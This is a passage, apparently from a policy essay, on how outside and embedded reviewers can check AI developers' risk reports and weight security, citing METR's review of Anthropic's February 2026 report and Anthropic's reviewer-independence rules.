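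Outside reviewers can deal with much of what remains by reading the confidential details and publishing only their judgement. Such reviews can be critical. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, written with access to non-public material, stated publicly that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That review was about automated research, but the same arrangement would work for the security of weights.

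Anthropic bars organisations with a financial stake in it from reviewing its reports, and bars individual reviewers who have close personal relationships with its staff. It promises a full review only when a report covers a model past its threshold for automated research and omits so much that outsiders can't assess the conclusion. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can also ask for one. Until either happens, Anthropic decides whether an outsider sees the six missing caveats.

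Anthropic has since committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would get deeper access than outside reviewers usually have, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this. Embedded evaluators would be insiders, and a spy could try to become one. The evaluators can do most of this work using permission records, logs and test results, so the developer doesn't need to let them copy the weights.
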